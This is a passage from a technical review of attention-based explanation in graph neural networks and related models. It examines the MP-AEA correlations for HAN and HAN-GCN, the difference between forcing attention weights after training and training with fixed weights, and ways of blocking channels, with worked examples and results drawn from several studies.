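4. Train the model with $R$ random seeds and correlate the path's attention weights with its shares across the runs:

$$\text{MP-AEA}(m) = \rho\Big(\big[\beta_m^{(1)}, \dots, \beta_m^{(R)}\big],\ \big[S_m^{(1)}, \dots, S_m^{(R)}\big]\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and the paper also reports Kendall's. With two meta-paths, the weights sum to one and so do the shares, so both paths give the same correlation and each model needs only one number per dataset. These are the values over 100 seeds:

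| Model and measure | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, Spearman | 0.618 | 0.069 | 0.872 |
| HAN-GCN, Spearman | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.961 |
| HAN, Kendall | 0.439 | 0.053 | 0.700 |
| HAN-GCN, Kendall | 0.414 | 0.601 | 0.860 |

HAN on DBLP has p-values of 0.496 for Spearman's measure and 0.432 for Kendall's. The other p-values are all $10^{-9}$ or smaller, but they test whether the correlation is zero. That is too low a standard, because the attention weight appears in the gradient score, and this alone could produce a Spearman correlation of 0.69, as in the earlier example. Both ACM values are below 0.69, so they are weak evidence of further agreement.

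Jiang and colleagues write that alignment is generally stronger with HAN-GCN, and they attribute this to the missing node-level attention. On ACM, however, the correlation falls from 0.618 to 0.562. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.48 to 0.73 and 0.41 to 0.69, so chance could easily account for the drop. The increases on DBLP and IMDB are too large for chance to explain.

### Why IMDB combines high alignment with over-commitment

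HAN-GCN on IMDB has the highest correlation in the table, 0.961, and it is also the model that did better with equal weights. The two results are compatible because MP-AEA computes its gradients from the loss for the predicted class, without using the true labels. MP-AEA measures dependence, and a model can depend heavily on the path it attends to and make more mistakes as a result.

The collapse may even help produce the high correlation. The gradient shares depend on the ratio of the two attention weights, which changes quickly when one weight is close to 1. A weight of 0.90 gives a ratio of 9, while a weight of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99. The order of the gradient shares in two runs with these weights would reverse only if the relative sensitivity of the encoders differed by more than a factor of 11 in the opposite direction. So if attention collapses further in some runs than in others,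 ranking the runs by gradient share will nearly always give the same order as ranking them by attention.

Jiang and colleagues describe attention on IMDB as a "stable proxy for explanation-derived meta-path importance". That is reasonable if importance means dependence. But the high correlation doesn't measure utility, which someone would need to know to decide whether a film database still needs its list of actors or directors. A low weight on one path in HAN-GCN would be a poor reason to delete its data, because giving that path more weight improved the predictions.

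### Why DBLP shows no alignment with HAN

On DBLP, the forced settings compare one path with the other, while MP-AEA compares one run with another. It can be zero even if attention and gradients favour the same path every time, and it can be perfect even if they always favour different ones. This table shows four invented runs of two models:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
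| Model A, attention on path 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | |
| Model A, gradient share of path 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Model B, attention on path 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | |
| Model B, gradient share of path 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

In model A, attention and the gradients both rank path 1 first in every run, but their small differences between runs don't match. In model B, attention always ranks path 1 second and the gradients always rank it first. HAN on DBLP could be like model A. Its attention may identify the conference path correctly in all 100 runs while the remaining variation in the weights is noise.

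How little would the weights have to vary for this to happen? Let $a$ be the standard deviation across runs of $\log(\beta_1/\beta_2)$, and let $b$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio between the two encoders' sensitivities. If the two logarithms are independent and normally distributed, and all nodes behave alike, then

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{a}{2\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}\right).$$

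Solving for $a/b$ gives the relative spread that would produce each reported correlation through the shared factor alone:

| $a/b$ | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.82 | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| HAN-GCN | 0.71 | 1.37 | 3.65 |

These ratios are hypothetical but not implausible. The correlation for HAN on DBLP has an approximate 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.27, and the upper end corresponds to a ratio of 0.29. If HAN's attention varied less than about a third as much as its encoder sensitivity, that would therefore be enough to explain the missing alignment, without any special failure of attention.

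The spread has to be measured in ratios here, too. Between weights of 0.68 and 0.72, the ratio changes by a factor of only 1.2, so modest differences between encoders could reorder the runs. Between 0.97 and 0.99, a narrower range, it changes by a factor of 3. A small standard deviation in the raw weights therefore doesn't show that the ratio hardly varied.

One would also expect the weights to be stable on DBLP. If one path is much better, training should push every run towards a similar mixture. If the paths are about equally good, as they may be on IMDB, different mixtures give similar training error, so the weights can differ between runs. MP-AEA could then be lowest where training consistently reaches a good mixture, and highest where the weights are most arbitrary.

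This account does not yet explain why HAN-GCN reached 0.793 on the same data. One possible reason is that HAN's gradient scores vary more. Suppose each of its eight attention heads contributes a gradient of length 1, at right angles to the others. The neighbours' gradient lengths then add up to $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ if all eight heads attend to the same neighbour, and to 8 if each attends to a different one. The path's score can therefore nearly triple depending on which neighbours the heads attend to, even if its fusion weight stays the same. HAN-GCN has fixed neighbour weights and no heads, so it lacks this source of variation.

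The gradient explainer was also a weaker standard for HAN-GCN on DBLP. Jiang and colleagues tested it by removing the nodes it ranked highest and measuring the effect on the predictions. With HAN on ACM, the effect was 32.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 3.8 for randomly chosen nodes. With HAN-GCN on DBLP, it was 7.2 compared with 6.4. Keeping only the highest-ranked nodes for HAN-GCN on DBLP gave a macro-F1 of 84.9, below the 87.7 for random nodes. With HAN on DBLP, where MP-AEA found no alignment, the explainer beat random choice on both tests. Both tests measure how well the explainer ranks nodes, so they are only indirect evidence about its totals for each path. Even so, the rise in MP-AEA from 0.069 with HAN to 0.793 with HAN-GCN isn't good evidence that HAN-GCN's attention is more faithful.

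HAN's weights on DBLP could also be misleading in a more serious way if its encoders produced longer embeddings in runs where their path had less weight. The two changes would cancel, so the gradient shares would stay about the same while the weights varied widely, and the weights would be a poor measure of each path's contribution. The spread of $\log(\beta_1/\beta_2)$ over the 100 seeds would help to distinguish this case from one in which the weights hardly vary, as would the correlation between attention and the gradient score after dividing out the attention weight. The paper charts the mean weights with their standard deviations but does not relate the spread to MP-AEA.

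### Retraining on selected neighbours

A path can carry useful information even if its weight is low or its attention score doesn't match the gradients. To test what information remains in a smaller graph, Jiang and colleagues kept only the nodes that the gradient explainer ranked highest around each target node. They measured macro-F1 on these smaller graphs with the existing model, then with a new model trained on them.

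When Jiang and colleagues removed a large share of the nodes from ACM, the retrained HAN model stayed close to the original. The model also lost fairly little without retraining, so most of the evidence seems to lie in a small neighbourhood that the explainer finds. On IMDB, HAN-GCN lost accuracy on the smaller graphs without retraining. Retraining recovered most of the loss, and at moderate to high levels of removal the retrained model sometimes beat the original. Jiang and colleagues suggest that removing weakly relevant neighbours reduces noise.

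That explanation fits IMDB, where connected movies often provide little information about genre. But the comparison did not include a model retrained on randomly chosen nodes, so removing neighbours at random might also have helped. The selection also passes information from the first model to the second, because the explainer ranks nodes by their effect on the first model's predictions. The experiment shows that useful information remains in the graph, but not how much of it was in the path that received little attention, because the explainer selected nodes rather than paths.

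### Collapse of attention over layers

Attention can also collapse when the channels are layers of a single graph network. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied attention over ten such channels in *Layer Embedding Deep Fusion Graph Neural Network*. Channel 0 holds a node's preliminary class scores, and each later channel averages the previous channel's scores over the node's neighbours. Channel 9 therefore includes information from nodes up to nine steps away.

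Xu and colleagues compared two pairs of graphs. In Cora and ACM, 81% and 82% of edges join nodes of the same class, while in BlogCatalog and Wisconsin only 40% and 21% do. Attention concentrated much more on the shallow channels, 0 to 4, in BlogCatalog and Wisconsin. Xu and colleagues call this weight collapse and argue that it makes the model rely too much on shallow information.

Their evidence that the collapse is harmful is less direct than the IMDB result. They replaced their own fusion method, a small nonlinear network, with attention, mean pooling or maximum pooling. All three lowered accuracy on every graph, most of all where edges usually join different classes. Collapse can't explain the drop with mean pooling, which gives every layer equal weight. A nonlinear network can also do things that no attention-weighted sum can, such as subtracting the neighbours' average from a node's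 own scores. This could help when neighbours usually belong to other classes, and it may account for much of the difference.

The concentration of attention may even have been appropriate. When Xu and colleagues added edges between nodes with similar features, attention spread more evenly over the layers on BlogCatalog and Wisconsin, where the new edges made the deep channels less noisy. On the other two graphs, it moved further towards the shallow channels, which they attribute to the extra edges blurring the deep ones. In both cases attention moved away from the channels that had become less informative. On IMDB, by contrast, HAN-GCN predicted better with equal weights, so that case counts as over-commitment. Forcing equal weights in a trained layer-attention model would show whether its collapse is also a mistake.

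## Fixing the weights after training or before it

HAN-GCN classified IMDB movies better with equal weights than with its learned ones, but the meaning of that result depends on whether the weights were made equal before or after training. Post-training forcing changes only the fusion weights of a finished model, so it tests that particular model. Training with fixed weights holds a new model's fusion weights at a forced setting throughout training, which tests how well a model can perform using those channels.

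Fixing the weights after training can give the opposite result from fixing them before it. Suppose channel 1's embedding is 1 for a comedy and 0 for a drama, while channel 2's is 0.2 for a comedy and 0 for a drama. The learned weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the head predicts comedy when the mixture is above 0.5. The mixture is 0.96 for comedies and 0 for dramas, so the model classifies every film correctly. If the tester puts all the weight on channel 2 after training, the mixture never exceeds 0.2 and the model predicts drama for every film. With equally common genres, macro-F1 falls from 1 to 1/3. But a new model trained with all the weight on channel 2 could learn a lower threshold and score 1, because channel 2 alone separates the genres.

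### What a new model can change

A channel with a fixed weight of 0 adds nothing to the mixture, so its encoder gets no gradient. Training with all the weight on one channel therefore produces a single-channel network. With $M$ channels, equal weights multiply every encoder's gradient by $1/M$, so no channel learns slowly just because its weight is lower than the others.

A model trained with equal weights can still end up with very unequal contributions from its channels if an encoder can increase its channel's influence by enlarging its own output. HAN has less freedom to do this. In the version that Wang, Ji and colleagues describe, all meta-paths between movies use the same projection matrix, so enlarging that matrix enlarges every path's embeddings together. In either case, a new model that matches the old one shows that training can reach the same score without learned weights, but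 not that the channels matter equally.

### How far forcing moves the mixture

With two channels, replacing the learned weights $\beta$ by forced weights $b$ changes the mixture by

$$h(b) - h(\beta) = (b_1 - \beta_1)\big(h^{(1)} - h^{(2)}\big).$$

For learned weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the forced settings give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{channel 1 only:}\quad & 0.05\,\big(h^{(1)} - h^{(2)}\big),\\
\text{uniform:}\quad & 0.45\,\big(h^{(2)} - h^{(1)}\big),\\
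\text{channel 2 only:}\quad & 0.95\,\big(h^{(2)} - h^{(1)}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Forcing channel 2 moves every node's mixture 19 times as far as forcing channel 1 does, and setting the weights equal moves it 9 times as far. These ratios depend only on the learned weights, not on what the channels contain.

In a model with a linear classifier like HAN's, let $t_m$ be the amount by which channel $m$'s embedding favours comedy over drama. The learned model predicts comedy when $0.95\,t_1 + 0.05\,t_2$ is positive, and channel 1 alone predicts it when $t_1$ is positive. The predictions differ only if $t_2$ has the opposite sign to $t_1$ and is more than 19 times as large in magnitude. So unless channel 2's embeddings are much longer than channel 1's, the learned model's predictions nearly match those from channel 1 alone, however informative channel 1 is. If channel 1 were pure noise, both sets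 of predictions would be close to chance and almost identical.

A close match between the score with learned weights and a single-channel score is therefore weak evidence that the learned weights favor the right channel. The single-channel score is more informative as a measure of how well this model can perform with that channel alone. If the model scores 0.90 both with its learned weights and with all the weight on channel 1, then channel 1 is enough for this model to reach 0.90, but another model might have reached 0.95 with channel 2.

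With more channels, forcing channel $m$ changes the mixture by $\sum_k \beta_k (h^{(m)} - h^{(k)})$. The length of this change is at most $1 - \beta_m$ times the largest distance between channel $m$'s embedding and any other channel's. A tester can report the average length over the test nodes next to each forced score, because a 10-point drop after a small change in the mixture means something different from the same drop after a large one.

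### Why a gain is stronger evidence than a loss

By the end of training, the head has adapted to mixtures made with weights near $\beta$. Forced weights give it mixtures unlike the ones it learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. Let $A(b)$ be the score after post-training forcing, and $T(b)$ the score of a new model trained with its weights fixed at $b$. The macro-F1 response of the existing model is then

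$$A(b) - S(\beta) = \big[T(b) - S(\beta)\big] - \big[T(b) - A(b)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in score when a new model can adapt to the forced weights. The second bracket, the adaptation gap, is the score the existing model loses because it hasn't adapted to them. In the comedy example, the first bracket is 0 and the adaptation gap is 2/3, so the whole loss comes from the shift.

A loss after forcing may therefore come from the channels or from the shift. A gain is harder to attribute to the shift, since unfamiliar mixtures should normally make predictions worse. If the adaptation gap is zero or positive and forcing produces a gain of 3 points, a model trained with those weights would gain at least 3 points.

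There are exceptions. Training with the forced weights may overfit, which could make the adaptation gap negative. A shift can also raise macro-F1 by correcting a bias. Suppose a model assigns too few movies to a rare genre, and equal weights shift every mixture in that genre's favour. The score could then rise even if the second channel carried no information about individual movies. Comparing the number of movies assigned to each genre before and after forcing would reveal such a change.

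In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a more basic objection: separating attention scores from the parameters that compute them "degrades the model itself", because training fitted all the parts to one another. The objection is strongest for models that compute new weights for each input, because forcing also removes the connection between the input and its weights. HAN, once trained, uses one weight vector for the whole graph, so there is no such connection to lose on a fixed test set. But its encoders and head have still adapted to that vector, so a drop in performance after forcing is ambiguous.

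The ambiguity also affects an argument in *Staying True to Your Word*. Tutek and Šnajder count fragile predictions in favour of interpretability because fewer alternative sets of weights then produce the same decision. But in the comedy example, the predictions are fragile only because the head's threshold suits the scale of channel 1. A model's sensitivity to its attention weights shows that they affect its output, but not that they identify the most informative channel.

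### Equal weights before and after training on the same data

Text classifiers provide a direct comparison of the two tests, with words in place of channels. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a recurrent network that weights the words of a document by attention, then trained the same network with every word's weight frozen at the same value. They measured F1 on the positive class, which is not macro-F1. (The IMDb dataset here consists of written film reviews and is unrelated to the film graph.)

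| Dataset | Average words | Learned attention | Trained with equal weights | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | −6.9 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | −3.9 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | −2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | −0.8 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | −0.4 |
| SST | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | −0.9 |

Learned attention did better every time, but some of the differences are small compared with the differences between implementations. For example, Jain and Wallace reported 0.88 for learned attention on IMDb, about the same as Wiegreffe and Pinter's result without learned attention.

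On the diabetes records, equal weights had a far larger effect when imposed after training than before it. Imposing them after training reduced the F1 of Tutek and Šnajder's classifier to 0. Wiegreffe and Pinter's very similar network, trained with equal weights and tested on the same data split, reached 0.706. Predicting diabetes for everyone would give 0.33, so their network had clearly learned the task. The two networks differ slightly in size and come from separate experiments, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.7. Most of the loss in Tutek and Šnajder's classifier therefore seems to occur because it had not adapted to equal weights during training.

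Document length may explain this. If a network puts nearly all its attention on one informative word, setting the weights equal after training cuts that word's share to about 1/1,858 in an average diabetes record, so the head gets almost none of the signal it learned to use. A network trained with equal weights can instead copy the signal into the vectors of many other words, because each vector in a recurrent network can carry information from the rest of the text.

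Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments supports this explanation. They trained a simpler network that handles each word separately and so can't copy information between words. Its F1 on the diabetes records was 0.699 when it learned its own attention and 0.404 with equal weights, a drop of 29.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the recurrent network. How much a model loses from training with fixed weights therefore depends on how well its encoders can compensate.

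They also trained the simpler network with attention weights copied from the recurrent network, which raised F1 to 0.753. On all four datasets they tried, the copied weights did better than both equal weights and the simpler network's own attention. This is evidence that the learned weights contain information another model can use. Forcing the original network's weights couldn't have shown that, because its encoder and head had adapted to those weights.

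Fusing two channels is a milder case, because equal weights never reduce a channel's share by more than half. The drastic loss on the diabetes records is therefore a poor guide to how large the loss is likely to be in HAN, although the mechanism is the same.

### Which version did the 2026 experiment use?

Jiang and colleagues write of "forcing attention" and call the forced settings interventions, which suggests that they changed the attention weights of trained models. But they say the purpose was to test whether the meta-paths carry different predictive signal, and training new models with fixed attention weights would test that better. The paper links to no code. A public repository, *Do We Really Need to Access the meta-path in Heterogeneous Information Networks*, contains HAN and HAN-GCN and uses the same three datasets. Its documentation doesn't mention the paper or describe an option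 for forcing attention, so it doesn't show whether the weights were fixed before or after training.

The choice changes what each result means:

| Result | If they forced trained models | If they trained new models |
|---|---|---|
| ACM and DBLP: the stronger path nearly matches the learned weights | This is expected if that path already had nearly all the weight. | A network with only that path can do nearly as well as one with both. |
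| ACM and DBLP: the weaker path scores much lower | The path may contain little information, or the model may be unable to use it alone. | The path supports a worse model, at least with this encoder and training method. |
| IMDB: equal weights beat HAN-GCN's learned weights | The trained model has a poor mixture for its own embeddings. | Learning the weights produced a worse model than keeping them equal. |

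Jiang and colleagues' two conclusions need different versions of the test. Training new models with fixed weights would be much better evidence that the meta-paths on ACM and DBLP differ in task-relevant signal, because forcing the weights of a trained model could make the weaker path look worse than it is. Forcing the weights after training is the better test of over-commitment on IMDB, because it changes the mixture but not the embeddings. If they trained new models on IMDB, equal weights may have helped by producing better encoders, and the old model's weights could still be the best ones for its own embeddings.

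If forcing the attention weights of a trained HAN-GCN raised its score, a user could get that improvement by changing two numbers. If the score rose only when the weights were fixed before training, the user would have to train the model again.

They do separate the two versions in their experiment on smaller graphs, where they warn that testing only the existing model can confuse the quality of an explanation with distribution shift. HAN-GCN's losses on IMDB before retraining suggest that this model doesn't cope well with unfamiliar inputs. If it still improved when they forced equal weights after training, that would be strong evidence against its learned mixture. The comparison is only suggestive, because removing neighbours disturbs the encoders and forcing the weights doesn't.

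### Equal weights in graph networks

The equal-weight variant of HAN was trained with fixed attention weights. Wang, Ji and colleagues trained each version of the network and took its final embeddings. They then classified each node by the labels of its five nearest neighbours among the embeddings, rather than with the network's own head, using 20% to 80% of the nodes as labelled examples. This measures how well the embeddings separate the classes and avoids applying a head to mixtures it was not trained on.

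The table below gives macro-F1 with learned weights minus macro-F1 with equal weights, in points:

| Dataset | 20% labelled | 40% | 60% | 80% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.36 | 0.38 | −0.49 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| DBLP | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| IMDB | −0.87 | 1.86 | 2.15 | 2.78 | 1.48 |

Each score is an average of ten repetitions, given without a standard deviation. The four columns all classify nodes from the same graph, so they are not independent experiments. On IMDB with 20% labelled, equal weights gave a higher macro-F1 but a lower micro-F1 (55.01 against 55.73).

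The most surprising result is on DBLP, where weighting all three paths equally lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 to 0.6 points and the clustering score (NMI) by 1.8. Wang, Ji and colleagues write that performance there "will drop significantly" with equal weights because the conference path is so dominant. The result suggests that learned weights can add little even when one path is far more useful than the rest, perhaps because the encoders compensate or the weaker paths do little harm.

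Yang and colleagues found similarly small drops, of 0.40 points on DBLP and 0.52 on ACM, when they removed semantic-level attention from HAN. They repeated the test on HGB, a multi-layer graph attention network that also accounts for edge types, by rescaling the attention values so that each relation contributed equally. Macro-F1 fell from 94.15 to 93.77 on DBLP and from 93.09 to 92.32 on ACM. They call the variants models "without semantic attention", which suggests that they trained them separately.

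Scores dropped in all four cases, so semantic-level attention probably helps a little, though hardly enough to be "essential". For the 0.40-point drop in HAN on DBLP, a 95% interval over 20 paired runs would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 0.85 points, and the paper doesn't report that standard deviation.

Another of their experiments varied which channels the model had. A one-layer HAN restricted to one-step meta-paths scored 79.43 on DBLP and 89.81 on ACM. Allowing up to four steps raised the scores to 93.60 and 92.82. Adding these channels changed the score about 35 times as much as learning to weight the channels did on DBLP, and about 6 times as much on ACM.

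### Equal weights in brain decoding

Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested training with equal weights more carefully in their brain-decoding experiments. They compared two attention models on brain recordings of imagined movements (9 people), responses to flickering lights (11 people) and responses to errors (16 people). They trained each model separately for each person with each of ten seeds, once with learned weights and once with equal weights throughout. This gave 720 pairs of runs, with the same data splits and training settings within each pair. They measured accuracy on the first two tasks and AUC on the third.

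Equal weights changed the mean score by between −0.36 and +0.04 points in the six comparisons, and every 95% interval included zero. The narrowest interval, −0.21 to +0.17, was for one model on imagined movements, and the widest, −1.15 to +1.23, was for the same model on responses to errors. Only three of the six intervals rule out a difference of 1 point or more in both directions. Wang, Lyu and colleagues therefore say that the result does not establish that the effect is exactly zero.

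Forcing the weights to be equal after training would have added little here, because the learned weights were already nearly uniform and the mixture would barely have changed. Training with equal weights also tests whether the models needed uneven attention earlier in training. The researchers measured the evenness of attention only in the finished models, so it may have been less even before then, but the models evidently didn't need that to reach their final scores.

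The researchers also sharpened attention by lowering the softmax temperature, which enlarges the differences between scores before the softmax. At the lowest temperature, attention became highly concentrated, and performance was 2.6 to 23.7 points lower than with equal weights. When they chose the temperature on validation data, the difference from equal weights ranged from −0.95 to +1.28 points, and every interval again included zero. These runs used only three seeds. At the default temperature, learned and equal weights differed by up to 1.13 points, three times the largest difference with ten seeds, which suggests how much comparisons with so few seeds can vary.

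### Removing attention heads after training

Research on attention heads, the parallel copies of attention within a layer, had already separated what a trained model needs from what helps it learn. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models, in some tests leaving a layer with only one. They found that a large percentage of heads could be removed without much effect on performance. Distribution shift can't explain this result, because the models had never trained without those heads, and the shift would have made any drop in performance larger.

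The finding doesn't show that a model trained with few heads would do as well. Michel and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training dynamics contribute to the benefit of having many heads. Extra heads could help a model find a good solution during training and then become unnecessary. If learned fusion weights work the same way, forcing them after training would reduce performance only a little, while fixing them before training would reduce it more.

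Later work changed the attention weights themselves. Hassid and colleagues tested pretrained language models with constant attention weights. Their experiment falls between fixing the weights after training and fixing them before it, because the new classifier could adapt to the constant weights but the pretrained layers couldn't. The brain-decoding study let the whole model adapt.

### Running both versions

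A tester who can afford to train new models can run both versions and measure the gap between them. Refitting only the head, as Hassid and colleagues did, helps to locate the cause of the gap. The full design has five steps:

1. Train the model normally with several seeds and record each run's weights and score.
2. Force each setting $b$ in the trained models and record $A(b)$.
3. Keep the encoders frozen and the weights at $b$, fit a new head on the training data, and record its score, $H(b)$.
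4. Train new models from the same seeds with their weights fixed at $b$, and record $T(b)$.
5. As a control, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the weights fixed at each run's learned values.

The control is necessary because refitting a head or restarting training can change the score even when the weights stay the same. If a new head raises the score by 2 points with the learned weights, a 2-point rise with forced weights is not evidence that the model adapted to them. Training a new model with the old model's final weights also tests whether those values are useful in themselves. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a similar test when they copied attention into a simpler network.

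Training settings chosen for learned attention, such as the learning rate, may suit fixed weights badly, so the tester should tune each version on the validation data with the same number of attempts. With two channels and five seeds, the design takes 25 full training runs, not counting tuning: five with learned weights, 15 with forced weights and five for the control. This is usually feasible for graph networks as small as HAN.

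The adaptation gap then splits into two parts:

$$T(b) - A(b) = \big[H(b) - A(b)\big] + \big[T(b) - H(b)\big].$$

The first part is what a new head recovers from the existing embeddings, and the second is what new encoders add. Here are invented macro-F1 scores for a model that scores 0.80 with its learned weights, and for which the control also gives 0.80:

| Setting | Forced after training, $A$ | New head, $H$ | New model, $T$ |
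|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Channel 2 only | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Uniform | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

After forcing, channel 2 looks far worse than channel 1. But a new model using channel 2 alone reaches 0.76, which cuts the loss from 0.35 to 0.04 because the whole model can adapt. A new head recovers 0.15 of the loss, and new encoders recover another 0.16. The existing model makes poor use of channel 2, but the 0.76 is more relevant to deciding whether to keep collecting that channel's data. With the uniform setting, a loss of 0.06 after forcing becomes a gain of 0.01 with a new model.

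If channel 2 had scored 0.45 in all three columns, the better explanation would be that it contains little this type of network can use. A forced score above the new model's score would be harder to explain. The new model may have overfitted, or training with both channels may have given the old model a better encoder than either channel could produce alone. Comparing the new model's training and test scores would help tell these apart, since overfitting should leave a wide gap between the two scores.

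## Forcing attention compared with blocking a channel

A new model trained with fixed weights shows what a channel could contribute, but not how the existing model uses it. Blocking the channel in the existing model can test that use more directly. The tester can set the channel's attention weight to zero, mask its input, or replace its content with that from another example.

| Intervention | What it changes | Question it answers |
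|---|---|---|
| Force all weight onto the channel | Fusion weights | Is this channel sufficient for the model? |
| Zero the attention to it | Fusion weights | Does the model need this channel? |
| Mask its input | The channel's embedding, and often the weights too | Does the model need the information in this input? |
| Swap in another example's content | The channel's embedding | Does the model read this channel's specific content? |

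### When zeroing one channel forces another

The usual way to zero a channel's attention is to add a large negative number to its score before the softmax. The softmax then divides the weight among the other channels in proportion to their original weights, which produces the leave-one-out setting. With two channels, the remaining one gets all the weight, so zeroing the actor path is the same intervention as forcing the director path, whatever the learned weights were. If macro-F1 falls by 10 points, saying that the actor path is necessary describes the same result as saying that the director path is not sufficient.

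The equivalence does not hold with three channels. The model may do well without the first channel because the other two together make up for it, even if neither is sufficient alone. With two channels, the equivalence holds only if the remaining weight is renormalised to 1. If the tester zeroes one weight and leaves the other at 0.3, the fused embedding is only 30% as long as it would be with full weight on the remaining channel. HAN would still predict the same class because its classifier has no offset, but other classifier heads might not.

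In their 2019 experiments on text classifiers, Serrano and Smith renormalised the attention weights to avoid shrinking the document's vector towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. In one test, they removed the item with the highest attention weight and, separately, a random item. For recurrent models that attend over the sentences of a document, in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the predicted class. Removing the top sentence usually had the larger effect on the output probabilities, but a large weight rarely meant that the sentence was necessary for the prediction.

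In another test, they removed items in order of attention until the prediction changed. When only one item is left, renormalising gives it all the weight, so the removals end in a single-channel setting. They also ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the prediction with fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test documents.

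Blocking has also produced evidence that attention weights reflect what channels contribute. Subedi, De and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Transformer-Based Foundation Model for Cross-Procedural Skill Assessment*, classified medical procedures as successful or not from optical recordings of brain activity. They dropped the recording channels that together held about 70% of the attention weight and, in a separate test, dropped the rest. Dropping the most-attended channels hurt performance more on every task, but it also removed more weight. If the model renormalises its weights, removing 70% of the total multiplies the remaining weights by 3.3, while removing 30% multiplies them by only 1.4. Dropping random sets of channels with the same total weight would have separated the effect of which channels were removed from the effect of how much weight was removed.

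### What masking and swapping change

Masking replaces a channel's input with a placeholder, so the encoder produces some other embedding $\tilde h^{(m)}$. Swapping replaces the embedding for example $x$ with the one the same encoder produced for a donor example $x'$. If the fusion weights stay fixed in both cases, the three ways of blocking move the mixture by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zeroing:}\quad & \frac{\beta_m}{1-\beta_m}\big(h - h^{(m)}\big),\\
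\text{masking:}\quad & \beta_m\big(\tilde h^{(m)} - h^{(m)}\big),\\
\text{swapping:}\quad & \beta_m\big(h^{(m)}(x') - h^{(m)}(x)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Zeroing enlarges the contributions of the other channels, while masking and swapping leave them unchanged. Swapping also uses an embedding that the encoder produces, so the head is less likely to receive an unfamiliar input.

Zeroing a channel's weight can make the channel look necessary even if it carries no information. Suppose channel 1 has the embedding 1 for every film, while channel 2 has 0.4 for comedies and 0 for dramas. With equal weights, the mixture is 0.7 for comedies and 0.5 for dramas, and a head with a threshold of 0.6 classifies every film correctly. Zeroing channel 1's weight gives channel 2 all the weight, so the mixtures fall to 0.4 and 0. Both are below the threshold, and the model predicts drama every time. Swapping channel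 1's embedding between films changes nothing, because the embedding is the same for every film.

The effect of masking depends on what the tester removes. Deleting all the co-actor links in HAN's film graph would leave each movie connected to itself, so the actor channel would still contain the words of the movie's plot description. Zeroing the channel would remove those words too. Masking also changes the scores from which HAN computes its fusion weights, so a tester who wants to isolate the effect of the embeddings should hold the weights at their recorded values.

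### Drug interactions in ColdDDI

*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied all three kinds of blocking to models that predict whether two drugs interact. The main language model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Its prompt named the two drugs and listed facts about them from a knowledge graph, such as which enzymes process each drug. Neither drug in a test pair had appeared in the interactions used for training.

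For some interacting pairs, the graph contains a shared mediator, such as an enzyme on which both drugs act. The benchmark also separates pharmacokinetic interactions, which change a drug's concentration in the body, from pharmacodynamic ones, which change its effect. Liang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer token, the position where the model produces its answer, to either the graph tokens or the drug names, in every layer and head. In a separate test, they replaced the names or the graph's entities with placeholders in the prompt. The table gives the changes in AUROC, another name for AUC:

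| Type of interaction | Shared mediator? | Zero attention to graph | Zero attention to names | Mask graph entities | Mask names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacokinetic | Yes | −0.219 | 0.000 | −0.080 | +0.015 |
| Pharmacodynamic | Yes | −0.191 | −0.002 | −0.029 | −0.006 |
| Pharmacokinetic | No | −0.061 | −0.040 | +0.004 | −0.044 |
| Pharmacodynamic | No | −0.081 | −0.036 | −0.016 | −0.034 |

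Both methods suggest that the model depends mainly on the graph when the graph contains a shared mediator. Without a shared mediator, the names matter more, although zeroing attention to the graph still has the larger effect.

The groups with a shared mediator also started with a higher AUROC, so it could drop more before reaching chance. It was 0.939 and 0.930 before the intervention, compared with 0.690 and 0.733 for the groups without one. Zeroing attention to the graph removed 50% and 44% of the AUROC above chance in the groups with a mediator, and 32% and 35% in those without. By this measure, the groups with a mediator still lost more, but the difference is smaller than in the raw changes.

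The attention results in the table come from one training seed, while the masking results are averages over three. Liang and colleagues later repeated the attention test with three seeds. On the pairs with a mediator, the mean changes were −0.208 and −0.191, close to the original values. On the pairs without a mediator, they were −0.017 and −0.074. The first of these had a standard deviation of 0.039, so the original −0.061 is weak evidence of an effect. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the changes on the pairs with a mediator were −0.210 and −0.222.

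Masking and zeroing attention had similar effects for the names, but zeroing did much more damage for the graph. The graph result is surprising because masking removes the entities for every token, while zeroing only stops the answer token from reading them directly. Liang and colleagues point out that their masking replaced only certain strings, while zeroing blocked all graph tokens. Zeroing may also do more damage because it redistributes attention. In one layer, graph tokens received about 22% of the answer token's attention for pharmacokinetic pairs with a mediator, and blocking them moved all of that weight to other tokens.

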